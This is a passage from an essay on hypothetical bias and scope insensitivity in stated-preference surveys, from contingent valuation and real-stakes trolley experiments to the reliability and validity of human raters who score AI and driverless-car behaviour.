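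Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grows with the amount. In their examples, the ratio of stated to real amounts is about 1 when people state $10, 1.5 at $21.50 and 2 at $32.50. Their simplest model predicts higher ratios, 1.84 at $7.18 and 2.59 at $26.55. The $31 median from the Alaska survey would be nearly twice the true figure by the first set of ratios, and further above it by the second. But some of this pattern may be built in, because exaggeration itself raises the stated amounts. The bias in the Alaska survey may also be smaller because it asked for a yes or no at a fixed price, and Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people choose than when they name a sum.

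Later reviews cover more studies. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) used 462 observations from 87 studies and estimated that hypothetical answers overstate real values by a factor of two. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 studies and focused on what makes the gap larger or smaller. It found that auctions did little better than a referendum vote, contrary to what many economists believed.

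People often exaggerate what they would pay when the choice is hypothetical, but not always. Loomis's (2014) review, *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, describes a survey on deer and elk hunting that he ran with two colleagues. Hunters said they would pay about half as much as their response to actual licence prices implied, probably because they suspected that a high answer would lead to a more expensive licence.

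### Warnings and second thoughts

The easiest remedy is for the interviewer to warn people, before asking the question, that respondents in earlier surveys said they would pay more than they really would, and to ask them not to do the same. Economists call this cheap talk. Loomis tallied eight estimates of its effect. The warning removed the bias in three, reduced it in three, made no difference in one and pushed answers below the real values in one. Some researchers have found that it works mainly on people who don't know the good well.

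Another remedy is to ask respondents who vote "yes" how sure they are, often on a scale from one to ten, and count the unsure ones as "no". In Loomis's tally of ten estimates, this removed the bias in six, reduced it in two and overcorrected in two. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that it worked better than warnings but can also overcorrect.

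Choosing the certainty cut-off is difficult. Counting only people who rate their certainty at seven or higher matches real donations fairly well, but researchers know this because they had real donations to compare with. When they can't run an experiment with real payments, they have to borrow a cut-off from a study of a different good. If free-riding made the real donations in that study too low, the borrowed cut-off will be too strict. Loomis sensibly recommends reporting results at several cut-offs, which shows whether a decision depends on which one is used.

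Jayson Lusk and Bailey Norwood tested a method very like proxy judgment. They asked people what others would pay, on the theory that people describe themselves as more generous than their neighbours. In two laboratory experiments, the answers about others matched what people really paid. This result may not carry over to a developer asking contractors about residents. A respondent can predict what others would pay by thinking honestly about himself, but that doesn't tell him how much a stranger suffers from something he has never been through.

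### When an honest answer pays

Warnings and follow-up questions address inaccurate answers but not their cause. Richard Carson and Theodore Groves asked when a self-interested person would have a reason to answer truthfully. They argued that this depends on consequentiality, the respondent's belief that their answer may affect what happens and what they will have to pay.

Suppose a programme is worth v to a respondent and would cost her t. If she says "yes", the chance that the programme goes ahead rises by a, and the chance that she has to pay rises by b. Leaving aside any dislike of risk, her expected gain from saying "yes" is

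a × v − b × t.

If a and b are equal and above zero, the gain is positive exactly when v is greater than t, so she does best by answering truthfully. Suppose the programme is worth $40 to her and would cost her $60. If voting "yes" adds one percentage point to both chances, it loses her 20 cents on average, so she votes "no".

If both a and b are zero, her answer makes no difference to her, and the theory makes no prediction. If a is positive and b is zero, "yes" is the better answer at any price, as long as she wants the programme at all. A promise to donate comes close to this case, which may be why so many Montana anglers made one. The hunters were in the reverse position, because they expected to keep their hunting whatever they said but thought a "yes" might raise its price.

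Loomis lists three requirements that Carson and Groves set for a survey. The answer must have some chance of affecting the respondent's own life, payment must be compulsory if the programme passes, as with a tax, and the question must offer only two options. With three options, a respondent whose favourite has no chance of winning may do better by backing her second choice. A referendum on a tax-funded programme, which the NOAA panel preferred, meets all three requirements if respondents believe that officials will take the result into account.

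The best tests use real referendums. Robert Johnston surveyed a small New England town about a planned water supply before the town voted on it. Residents knew that the survey would help decide whether to hold the vote. The share who said "yes" in the survey did not differ statistically from the share who voted "yes" four months later. Christian Vossler and Sharon Watson compared a survey with a Massachusetts vote on using property tax to pay for open space and historic buildings. Support was 50.7 per cent in the survey and 53.5 per cent in the vote.

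Among respondents who thought the survey would have consequences, the figure was 57.4 per cent, slightly further from the real result. This comparison supports well-made referendum surveys, but it doesn't show that believing in the consequences made people more accurate. Laboratory work provides some evidence that it can. Yohei Mitani and Nicholas Flores gave people known values for a good and told them the chances of getting it and of having to pay. When the two chances were equal, people revealed their true values, as the formula predicts. Penn and Hu also found that consequentiality reduces the bias across their much larger set of studies.

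All this evidence concerns people who would pay for something they wanted. In most of the experiments, the real payment was a reasonable measure of what the thing was worth to the person, because they were spending their own money.

### Mice, shocks and other people's money

Experiments on moral choices are a closer comparison, because a rater judges harm to other people. Psychologists have long used "trolley problems", in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Almost all of that research uses hypothetical choices.

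Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a trolley dilemma that seemed real. A student at Ghent University entered a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked, but the students learned this only afterwards. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16 per cent did not press the button. Of another 83 who only read about the situation, 34 per cent said they would not press it.

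People who merely imagined the choice were twice as likely as those who faced it to let five mice suffer rather than hurt one. On average, the students said they were 55 per cent certain that no shock would come. But most felt very uncomfortable, and excluding those who were convinced the shock was fake did not change the results.

All the students had also judged ten written dilemmas. Their judgments predicted the second group's answers about the mice but not the first group's actions. The judgments also predicted how much doubt and discomfort students felt at the cages. Critics replied that a clear link in one group and an unclear link in another do not prove that the two links differ. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point. They had too few participants to test the difference, and they called their study "far from conclusive".

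In a later, larger experiment, answers to written dilemmas did predict real choices to some extent. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, had 794 people choose whether to let two human volunteers get a real, painful shock or redirect it to a third. The paper describes the link between answers and choices as moderate, while Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for general readers.

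Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found a similar result over a much longer gap. He recruited 301 people from an online platform who had answered trolley problems four or five years earlier, and let them decide which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. Those who had always chosen the fewest deaths in the earlier questions were 13 percentage points more likely to always destroy the fewest bonuses. The stakes were small, but his participants resemble AI raters more than students in a laboratory do, because they were paid to give judgments online.

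Hypothetical moral answers contain some information about what a person will do, but much less than a developer would want if each answer had to be right. They also leave out circumstances that change people's minds. In the shock experiment, participants watched the volunteers suffer and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. A contractor who sees one ten-second clip cannot make that adjustment, because he doesn't know what each person has already endured.

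Bringing raters physically closer to the people affected may not help by itself. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, physical proximity to the volunteers had no significant effect on choices. But *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports research in which people who felt closer to a potential victim were less willing to sacrifice them. A difference of a few steps in a laboratory is also a poor test of how distance affects a contractor judging events on a street in another country.

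Real choices are also a less authoritative standard for judging hypothetical answers when someone else bears the harm. An angler's $20 payment is evidence of what the stream is worth to him, but a student's decision to press a button is no evidence of how much the shock hurts. Bostyn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Oriel FeldmanHall and others, in which people were more willing to harm someone for money when the choice was real than when they imagined it. That difference does not show that the victim's pain was smaller when the choice was real. The hypothetical answers predicted behaviour poorly, but they may still have been the better judgment of how much the harm mattered.

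### Cars for other people

The same problem appears with driverless cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online studies on cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of people. Participants approved of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in a car that always protected its passengers. They also disapproved of a law requiring self-sacrificing cars and said it would make them less willing to buy a driverless car.

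These studies compare one hypothetical answer with another, since no participant bought a car or came to any harm. People answered as citizens when asked which car is right, and as passengers when asked which they would ride in. The researchers call this a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to leave good behavior to others. They add that legally requiring the car people consider right could lead to more deaths, if it put people off cars that are safer overall.

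For remote rating, this is partly an advantage, because the contractor will never ride in the car and has no reason to favour the passenger. But he gives up nothing by being fair, and the participants who approved of sacrificing passengers were just as fair until they imagined themselves in the car. His ratings can show which behaviour people approve of as outsiders, but they are probably a poor forecast of which cars people will accept.

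### What carries over to raters

The contractor's score has some chance of changing how the cars drive, just as a survey vote has some chance of changing policy. But a calmer street that he will never visit is worth almost nothing to him and costs him nothing. In the formula for survey votes, v and t are therefore both effectively zero, and so is his expected gain, whatever he answers. Consequentiality is only half met, because his answer can affect the outcome but he has almost no stake in it.

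The theory therefore doesn't predict whether the rater will lie or tell the truth. His score will depend on his conscience, his instructions and his pay. If the developer pays him for agreeing with other raters, he earns the most by guessing what they will say, and "Six, because it hit nothing" is an easy answer for all of them to guess.

Because the seven-point scale offers more than two options, it also lets raters exaggerate. A contractor who dislikes driverless cars and thinks a clip deserves a four can lower the average further by giving it a one. Asking raters to choose the better of two clips leaves less room for this, but it doesn't record how much better they think that clip is.

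It would be a mistake for developers to borrow a correction from the payment studies and divide every rating of harm by two or three. Suppose a close pass reduces the woman's welfare by 4 points and the contractor puts the loss at 2. Dividing his rating by two gives 1, which increases the error from 2 points to 3. Survey respondents usually overstate what they would pay because they can support a programme they like without paying anything. Raters' errors have no such consistent direction. A rater may overstate a harm because marking a car down has no consequences for him and looks conscientious, or understate it because he knows how the clip ends and wants to get on to the next one. The experiments on moral choices don't show which way raters err either, since they measure how people treat victims and not how accurately they estimate a victim's loss.

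The standard remedies for hypothetical bias are much less useful with remote raters, because nobody knows in advance which way the raters are likely to err. A warning has to tell people the direction of their likely error. Surveys can also ask people how certain they are and count an unsure "yes" as a "no", but when a contractor is unsure whether a woman in a clip was frightened, neither answer is a safe default. A developer could still use the contractor's doubt to decide which clips to show to someone who lives on the street where they were filmed. But this would miss any mistake the contractor is sure about, and he may be completely sure if he never noticed the woman.

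The developer can give the contractor a financial reason to predict a resident's score accurately. The resident scores an event from her own experience, the contractor scores the clip without seeing her answer, and his pay falls with the square of the gap between the two scores. If he thinks her score is equally likely to be 2 or 6, his best answer is 4, his honest average guess. The developer would need residents' scores for only a random sample of clips, as long as the contractor cannot tell which clips are in it. The payment rewards care and honesty, and the sample would also show how far his guesses usually are from residents' scores and whether they tend to be too high or too low.

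## Surveys that vary the size of the harm

Because the existence of a distant coast isn't sold, economists who use surveys to estimate its value usually have no real payments to compare with the answers. They can still compare the answers with one another. A scope test checks whether stated values or ratings change when the size of the benefit or harm changes. For example, a household that would pay something to clean up one polluted lake should pay more to clean up that lake and five hundred others.

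In an external test, researchers ask separate random groups about different sizes of harm, without telling them about the other versions. In an internal test, they ask the same person to value several sizes. Internal tests are much easier to pass, because anyone who has just offered $20 for one lake can see that the answer for five hundred should be higher. A contractor who scores a single clip, without seeing others from the same street, is more like a respondent in an external test.

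The embedding effect is the finding that people state about the same value for a small good as for a larger one that contains it. Since 1984, economists and psychologists have argued over whether it is a fault of contingent valuation itself or only of some surveys that use it.

### Lakes, rescue equipment and birds

That year the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told a workshop at the US Environmental Protection Agency about a short telephone survey. Toronto residents had said how much extra tax they would pay to maintain fish stocks, either in all of Ontario's lakes or only in those of Muskoka, a small part of the province. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch later described the sum for the whole province as "only slightly higher". Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that they never reported a statistical test, and calculates from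 Kahneman's graph that the difference was about 50 per cent. That is more than a slight difference, but it is still small given how much larger the province is than Muskoka, so the correction doesn't remove the problem.

Kahneman and Knetsch published a fuller experiment in 1992, again by telephone. One group said what it would pay for better environmental services, then how much of that sum was for disaster preparedness, and then how much of that was for rescue equipment and personnel. Another group started with disaster preparedness, and the last group valued only the rescue equipment. The mean answers were:

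| | Started with environmental services (66 people) | Started with disaster preparedness (78 people) | Rescue equipment only (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $135.91 | – | – |
| Disaster preparedness | $29.06 | $151.60 | – |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14.12 | $74.65 | $122.64 |

In the bottom row, people asked only about rescue equipment value it at $122.64, while people asked about it after two larger goods value it at $14.12. Carson replies that economic theory predicts such a fall, because someone who has already hypothetically bought a large package has less money left and less need for the next item. He thinks these falls will often be large, though 88 per cent is a lot to explain this way.

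The external scope test uses only each group's first answer. These were $135.91, $151.60 and $122.64, and the largest good did not get the highest value. Carson blames the wording, since people who heard only "environmental services" had little reason to think this included the disaster programme that interviewers described at length to the next group. The experiment is weak evidence for either side because each group had fewer than eighty people.

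In the best-known test, William Desvousges and colleagues, working for Exxon, gave questionnaires to shoppers in Atlanta malls. Shoppers read that migrating birds mistake uncovered oil ponds for water and drown in them, and that nets over the ponds would prevent this. Depending on the version, the number of birds that died each year was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Shoppers offered on average $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 for all three versions.

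The questionnaires also told shoppers that the deaths were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which critics of the method usually leave out. Carson argues that many professional ecologists given this information would have varied their answers just as little. Michael Hanemann later repeated the survey in the same kind of setting, with 1 per cent of the population at risk in one version and 10 per cent in the other, and found a sizeable difference in what people would pay.

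Carson's argument works for a shopper who wants the species to survive, because a loss of 2 per cent hardly threatens it, but not for one who minds that birds drown in oil, since the largest version has a hundred times as many drowned birds as the smallest. The survey results can't be used to distinguish these shoppers. Carson himself, in his 1997 review, counts the bird study as evidence of insensitivity, but he doubts how much a quick survey in a shopping mall can prove.

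A few large answers can also change the result. David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who talked through their reasoning. The means were $84, $62 and $122, which did not rise consistently with the number of birds. Without the two highest answers, the means were $54, $62 and $88, which did.

### Why the numbers barely move

Kahneman and Knetsch thought people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing. They called this a "warm glow", the economist James Andreoni's term for the pleasure people get from the act of giving itself. If shoppers offer money for that feeling, the amount should depend on how good it feels to help and hardly at all on how many birds they save.

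Carson notes that in Andreoni's model, people get no warm glow from paying taxes anonymously, which is how most of these surveys ask people to pay. Economists who regard motives as irrelevant would also count an $80 offer made for the warm glow as $80 of value to the giver, but the offer would not show how much harm the ponds do.

People offer very different sums for different good causes, which contradicts the most extreme form of the theory, that they offer roughly the same sum for any of them. Carson lists survey averages from $0.65, for a plan to let Florida anglers catch more pompano, to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment. But these are different kinds of goods, and people may value a fishing plan and a medical treatment differently while still ignoring how many more fish the plan would let anglers catch.

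In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) offer a broader explanation. They argue that a person asked about birds in oil ponds pictures a typical victim, perhaps an exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and reacts emotionally to it. The dollar figure the person gives reflects the strength of that reaction. The mental image doesn't include the number of birds, so the number has little effect on the answer unless something draws attention to it.

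One study suggests that the dollar amounts people say they would pay behave much like other ways of expressing an attitude. In it, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged some of 37 public issues. Some said what they would pay for a proposed remedy, and others rated the importance of the problem, their political support for the remedy or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The issues ranked in much the same order on all four measures, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

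This theory predicts that ratings will be as insensitive to numbers as dollar amounts are, so it is the most relevant explanation for a contractor using a seven-point scale. It also predicts how people will use a number once they notice it. In an unpublished study by Kahneman and Ritov, people judged the decline of species in a coastal reserve, with the species and the size of the decline varying between questions. A steeper decline raised both importance ratings and contributions, but by about the same amount for an appealing species as for an obscure one. People had added the size of the decline to their feeling about the species, although they should have multiplied the two to get the total harm.

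Suppose a loud event harms a household by 10 points and a quiet one by 1 point, and a rater accounts for repetition by adding 3 points to any event that happens ten times a night. The rater will score ten loud events at 13 and ten quiet ones at 4, when the correct totals are 100 and 10. The rater correctly ranks the loud events as worse than the quiet ones but underestimates their harm by 87 points.

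People make similar mistakes about their own experience. Kahneman and colleagues describe experiments in which participants reported their discomfort continuously during painful medical procedures, loud noise or unpleasant films, and later judged the episode as a whole. Their later judgments depended on typical moments and on how the episode ended, but little on how long it lasted. Adding a period of milder pain at the end made people remember the episode as less bad. So if someone asks the woman on the street in the morning how bad her night was, her answer may also leave out most of the forty stops. It would be more reliable for her to record each stop as it happens.

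A much simpler possibility is that extra units are worth less. Someone who wants a clean lake to swim in gains a great deal from the first and little from the fiftieth. If so, values should rise with the number of lakes but level off, and people should offer less for a second lake once they have the first. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the sums are too small for respondents to be running out of money, and that it would be good news for polluters if cleaning a few lakes satisfied the public's wish for clean lakes. The second point warns about the consequences of the explanation more than it refutes it, and a few clean lakes may be enough for people who only want somewhere to swim.

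Defenders of contingent valuation mostly blame these failures on poor surveys. Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson warned in 1989 that respondents may value something larger or smaller than the researcher intended, or doubt that anyone will deliver it. Such doubt can hide a real difference in value, because people discount large promises more than modest ones. In a survey by Richard Ready, people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving three quarters of them, probably because they found the larger plan implausible. If poor surveys are to blame, the failures should be most common in short telephone and shopping-mall surveys and should disappear when researchers explain the good properly. This happened in Douglas Krieger's research on warnings about toxic chemicals in fish, where the pilot survey found no difference in value between a full programme and a partial one, but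 the redesigned survey found one.

Carson's best examples are two large surveys with face-to-face interviews and carefully written descriptions. One concerned deposits of the pesticide DDT off Los Angeles, and the other a conservation zone at Kakadu in Australia. In both, people offered to pay almost twice as much for the larger good, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Kahneman and colleagues do not accept the Los Angeles result. The smaller version of the problem harmed two rather obscure fish, the white croaker and the kelp bass, and the larger version added the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. People who simply named a sum for the most appealing animal on the list would also have paid more for the larger version. This objection seems right, because researchers testing sensitivity to quantity have to add more of the same thing.

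### How often surveys pass

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, treated embedding as a long-known, unsolved problem. They wrote that the studies by Kahneman and by Exxon's researchers were the only quantitative tests they knew of. Carson searched the literature and listed more than thirty studies since 1984 in which separate groups gave significantly different values for different amounts. In 19 of these, passive-use value was probably important. He found only a handful of clear failures, most of them in small or hurried surveys.

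Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) reviewed the literature again in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*. Only a little over a third of the studies passed the scope test, and the others failed or had mixed results, according to Whitehead's (2024) summary of their count in *They doth protest too much, methinks*.

The counts differ partly because Carson's is a list of successes, and a study could qualify with one significant difference among several comparisons. His list also includes two Exxon studies that he counts as successes only after reanalysis. In one, the original researchers asked about wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres and found no significant difference in value. Carson and Nicholas Flores reanalysed the answers with a test that accounted for the order of the sizes, and found that value rose with acreage.

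The later count can be unfair in the other direction. It included several papers by Whitehead, an environmental economist. For one of them, he and his co-authors had run the analysis in several ways and found a significant effect in only some. A referee called the varying results "nonsense" and the editor agreed, so Whitehead and his co-authors published a single version, which Desvousges and colleagues counted as a pass. They classed another of his papers as mixed because it did report the different analyses. Neither count is a reliable estimate of how often surveys pass, but together they rule out the claim that surveys always fail.

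A pass in either count means only that the difference was statistically significant. With enough respondents, a survey could pass because people offered $81 for 200,000 birds and $80 for 2,000. The NOAA panel had asked for adequate responsiveness, and Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, argues that researchers should judge whether the size of the difference is plausible. He suggests using the scope elasticity, which is roughly the percentage rise in value when the good grows by one per cent. One way to calculate it is

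elasticity = ln(larger value / smaller value) / ln(larger size / smaller size).

An elasticity of 1 means that value rises in proportion to size, and 0 means that it does not rise at all. Applying the formula to some of the published figures gives these results:

| What changed | Increase in size | Increase in stated value | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
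| Risk of death from chlorinated water | about 600 times | $3.78 to $15.23 | 0.22 |
| Non-fatal road injuries prevented | 3 times | 29 per cent | 0.23 |
| Wilderness protected | about 10 times | $28.54 to $78.90 | 0.44 |

A survey found that people would pay only 28 per cent more for all 57 wilderness areas in four western states than for one of them. It was part of an Exxon-funded study that also found no difference among three areas.

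No theory determines what the elasticity should be. Whitehead objects to a book, funded largely by the oil company BP, that treats 0.20 as the cut-off for a plausible value. Three of the four results above would meet that cut-off. But at an elasticity of 0.20, a harm ten times as large raises the stated value by only 58 per cent. That may accurately reflect how much more someone in Ohio minds the larger harm, but it would greatly underestimate the increase in the harm itself.

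### Adding up the parts

Diamond and Hausman wanted a test that diminishing value could not excuse. It follows from the meaning of willingness to pay. Suppose the most a household would pay to clean lake A is $30. If it pays that and gets the clean lake, it is exactly as well off as before, because $30 was its limit. Suppose that it would then pay at most $12 more to clean lake B. If it pays this too, it is once again exactly as well off as it was at the start. It has now paid $42 for both lakes without gaining or losing, so $42 must be the most it would pay for the pair:

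value of A + value of B once A is secured = value of A and B together.

The $12 already reflects the fact that a second clean lake matters less to this household. Suppose that one group of respondents offers an average of $30 for lake A. A second group, told to imagine that lake A is already clean and paid for, offers an average of $28 for lake B, and a third offers an average of $33 for both. With a large enough sample, the survey passes an ordinary scope test because $33 is more than $30, but it fails the adding-up test because the first two offers total $58 rather than $33.

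The test is sound but difficult to run, because respondents have to imagine that they already have lake A and have paid for it. Whitehead calls it a useful check on consistency but flawed in concept, partly because it depends on this imaginary situation. Carson adds that people fail it with ordinary goods. Ian Bateman and colleagues tried it by asking students to value coffee and pizza, and the values did not add up.

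This last point suggests that the surveys may fairly represent how people really choose. But if people's choices about coffee and pizza are inconsistent, those choices are also an unreliable measure of how much people benefit.

Very few surveys of public goods allow the test, and Desvousges and colleagues found only three studies in which they could judge the size of the response. They judged it inadequate in all three, including one that had passed the usual scope test. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who ran that study, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that the critics had misread the situations described in the survey and that the critics' criteria could not be applied to it.

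In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) split a package of water improvements into parts and asked people to value each part as if the earlier ones were already in place. They followed the procedures that Carson and Groves recommend for getting truthful answers. The values of the parts did not add up to the value of the whole, and the researchers concluded that either the survey had failed to get truthful answers or people's true preferences do not follow standard theory.

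Whitehead thinks the data were too poor to show either. At some prices, the share of people who said "yes" rose when the price rose. He estimated in 2024 that the parts add up to $1,114 and that the whole package is worth between $234 and $2,062. Since the sum falls within that range, he says, the survey does not fail the test. But the range is so wide that the sum could be twice the true value of the whole and still fall within it, so the result gives no reason to think the answers add up.

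There are possible conflicts of interest in this part of the dispute too. Whitehead writes that BP funded the critics' work after its Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and that he consulted for the state of Florida on the damage from the same spill. He also admits that his first reply to the critics contained a statistical error he had taught undergraduates for years to avoid.

### "Hopeless"

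In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), Jerry Hausman, a leading critic of the method, recalled that in 1994 he had been only dubious about it, while Peter Diamond had thought it hopeless. He now agreed with Diamond. He listed three lasting problems: people overstate what they would pay, willingness to accept is far higher than willingness to pay, and survey answers still show embedding. He thought embedding was the hardest to fix, because he believed that respondents often have no settled preferences and invent their answers "on the fly". He also examined a prominent survey by recognised experts and found its answers implausible and inconsistent.

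Hausman imagined a future survey that would ask one group to value Prince William Sound, where the Exxon Valdez ran aground. A second group would hear that it had been saved and would value a fictitious Prince Andrew Sound, and a third would value both. He predicted that all three groups would name similar sums, so the first two groups' sums would add up to far more than the third's. Nobody had run this experiment, so his prediction was a guess, but the result with river and lake quality three years later was consistent with it. He was willing to reconsider if surveys routinely passed adding-up tests. Until researchers solved all three problems, he wrote, surveys should have "zero weight" in public decisions.

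Carson replied in the same issue of the journal that good surveys do pass scope tests. He said that theory predicts the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up, and that the gap also appears in real markets. He also pointed out that leaving a loss out of the calculation amounts to valuing it at zero. Hausman preferred to have experts work out what it would cost to restore the damaged habitat. Carson objected that this cost has no direct connection with what the public loses. Taken to an extreme, this approach would let someone destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and make up for it with prairie in Nebraska.

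Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012) wrote the overview for the same issue, *From Exxon to BP*. They drew on behavioural as well as standard economics to set out criteria by which readers could judge the method's validity. Carson cites their finding that survey results compare well with real votes on nearly identical proposals. In *From Hopeless to Curious?*, Haab, Interis and colleagues, including Whitehead (2013), argued that surveys do tend to pass scope tests and that there is little reason to treat the adding-up test as decisive. They concluded that the question of the method's validity was still open and that dismissing the method was unwarranted.

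Hausman's "zero weight" goes too far for a survey that asks whether people would vote for a specific programme at a given price, because the results of real votes support such surveys. His scepticism is better founded when an analyst wants to know how much worse a large loss is than a small one. A vote on one programme can't show that, and in the four surveys whose elasticities are given above, the larger size raised the stated value by between 10 and about 300 per cent.

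### What a fail or a pass proves

If survey respondents give the same answer for 2,000 birds and 200,000, nobody can use their answers to work out a value per bird, or to decide whether saving the larger number is worth a hundred times the cost. The respondents may still care about birds. They may have pictured a single victim, been given a badly explained question, or had no interest in the extra birds, and the matching answers don't show which.

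When a household values its own loss, its answer need not rise with the size of the harm. If it would be just as sorry about 2,000 dead birds as about 200,000, equal answers are correct. A remote rater's answer should reflect the size of the harm, because he is estimating what happened to other people. If a car wakes thirty households instead of one, and each loses the same amount of sleep, the harm is thirty times as great, even if the rater feels little more about it. A household that hears thirty cars may get used to the noise, but the rater's own fading interest is not evidence that it does.

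A rater can pass scope and adding-up tests and still underestimate the harm. Suppose one event harms a resident by 10 points and ten events harm her by 100, while a rater scores them at 1 and 10. His answers have a scope elasticity of 1 and add up correctly, but he has missed nine tenths of the harm. He could get the proportions right just by counting cars, without knowing what it is like to live beside them. Someone would have to compare his scores with hers to find the error.

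## Consistency tests on people who rate AI behaviour

A developer who has no scores from residents can still check whether raters agree with themselves and with one another. These tests measure reliability, which is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well the measurement captures what its users want to know. Unreliable ratings are a warning sign, but reliable ones may still measure the wrong thing, as happened in a study of driverless trains.

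### People near railway tracks

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, ran three experiments, each with 33 non-experts. Each participant saw 48 sequences of ten still images, with between one and fifteen people near railway tracks. Red patches marked the people an AI system had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed the patches by hand to control which mistakes appeared. Participants answered "How well has the AI done its job?" on a scale from 0 to 100, first for each image and then for the whole sequence. A video had told them that the system's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge danger.

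In every experiment, the system found everybody in a third of the sequences and missed somebody who was hard to see in another third. The remaining sequences had obvious misses in the first experiment and false alarms, such as a highlighted safety vest, in the second. In the third experiment they had both a hard-to-see miss and a false alarm. Sequences without mistakes scored about 95. When the only mistake was missing someone hard to see, the average ratings were:

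| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such sequences | 66.2 | 65.3 | 71.5 |
| Missed person in the train's path, under 40 metres away | 36.3 | 38.3 | 44.8 |
| Missed person outside the train's path, over 80 metres away | 81.9 | 80.1 | 84.9 |
| One person in the scene | 57.4 | 50.9 | 61.7 |
| Two to four people | 72.6 | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| Five to seven people | 75.9 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
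| Eight or more people | 58.7 | 57.8 | 66.1 |

The missed person's position changed the rating by 40 points or more, which was more than anything else in the study did. Participants had been asked about detection, but many seem to have judged the risk of a collision instead. They did this similarly in all three experiments, so a developer who checked only whether the results repeated would have found nothing wrong.

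For people near the tracks, danger arguably matters more than detection. But participants judged danger almost entirely by people's position, while train drivers also look at what people are doing and try to guess what they will do next. The ratings are therefore only a rough measure of danger, and a poor measure of detection.

Ratings rose with the number of people in the scene, up to seven, then fell for larger groups. The study varied how many people were present, not how many the system missed, so this pattern doesn't show that raters failed a scope test. A system that misses one person out of six has still found five, so a rater may reasonably score it higher than a system that missed the only person there. Müller also points out that the sequences with large groups tended to show people in danger, for example crossing the tracks. A clean test would keep the scene the same and change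 only the number of people missed.

Comparing ratings by the number of images in which the system missed someone is closer to a test of whether raters respond to quantity. In the first experiment, ratings averaged 68.9 when it missed someone in two of the ten images, 55.5 for three, 56.1 for four to nine and 57.8 for all ten. Participants minded more when the system missed someone in three images than in two, but they did not mind more when it missed them in all ten. The sequences differed in other ways too, including the time between images, so this is only weak evidence that raters neglect duration.

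Participants' ratings also didn't combine by simple addition or averaging. A false alarm on its own lowered the rating by about 16 points, but only by 6 in a sequence that already had a miss. Participants also rated whole sequences lower than the average rating of the ten images in them (54 compared with 69 when the misses were obvious). A developer who averages ratings of short clips may therefore reach a different verdict from one who asks raters about the whole trip, and it isn't obvious which is right.

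### Severity, and who defines it

A rater can also be insensitive to how bad something is. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They picked four pairs of similar requests, each with one request they judged to be worse. In one pair, the milder request was for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the worse one was for an account of days of abuse, including the cat's injuries.

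The researchers compared each person's scores for the two requests in a pair, which gave 392 comparisons. In 27 per cent of these, the person scored the worse request more than 15 points higher. In 65 per cent the two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 8 per cent the person scored the milder request more than 15 points higher.

Part of the problem is that the scale has a maximum, so someone who gives 90 to the milder request has only ten points left for the worse one. The average gap was 23 points for a pair about school records, which had lower scores, and only 5 or 6 points for the other three pairs. The contractor's seven-point scale has a similar limit at the bottom. If he gives the lowest score to a car that frightens a child, he can't give a lower one to a car that hits a child. The result also depends on one researcher's view of which request was worse.

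Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, measured how responsive groups of raters were to severity. People from 30 demographic groups, each defined by age, gender and ethnicity, had scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Trained raters had separately labelled the images safe or unsafe, following written guidelines.

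The researchers' "monotonic precision area" measures how well a group orders images by severity. It is high if the share of unsafe images rises with each step up the scale. If trained raters call 40 per cent of a group's twos unsafe, and also 40 per cent of its threes, the developer learns nothing from the difference between a two and a three. Their "weighted recall area" measures how well a group separates safe images from unsafe ones, and is in effect the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A group can separate images well but order them badly if its scores of one, two and three all mean much the same.

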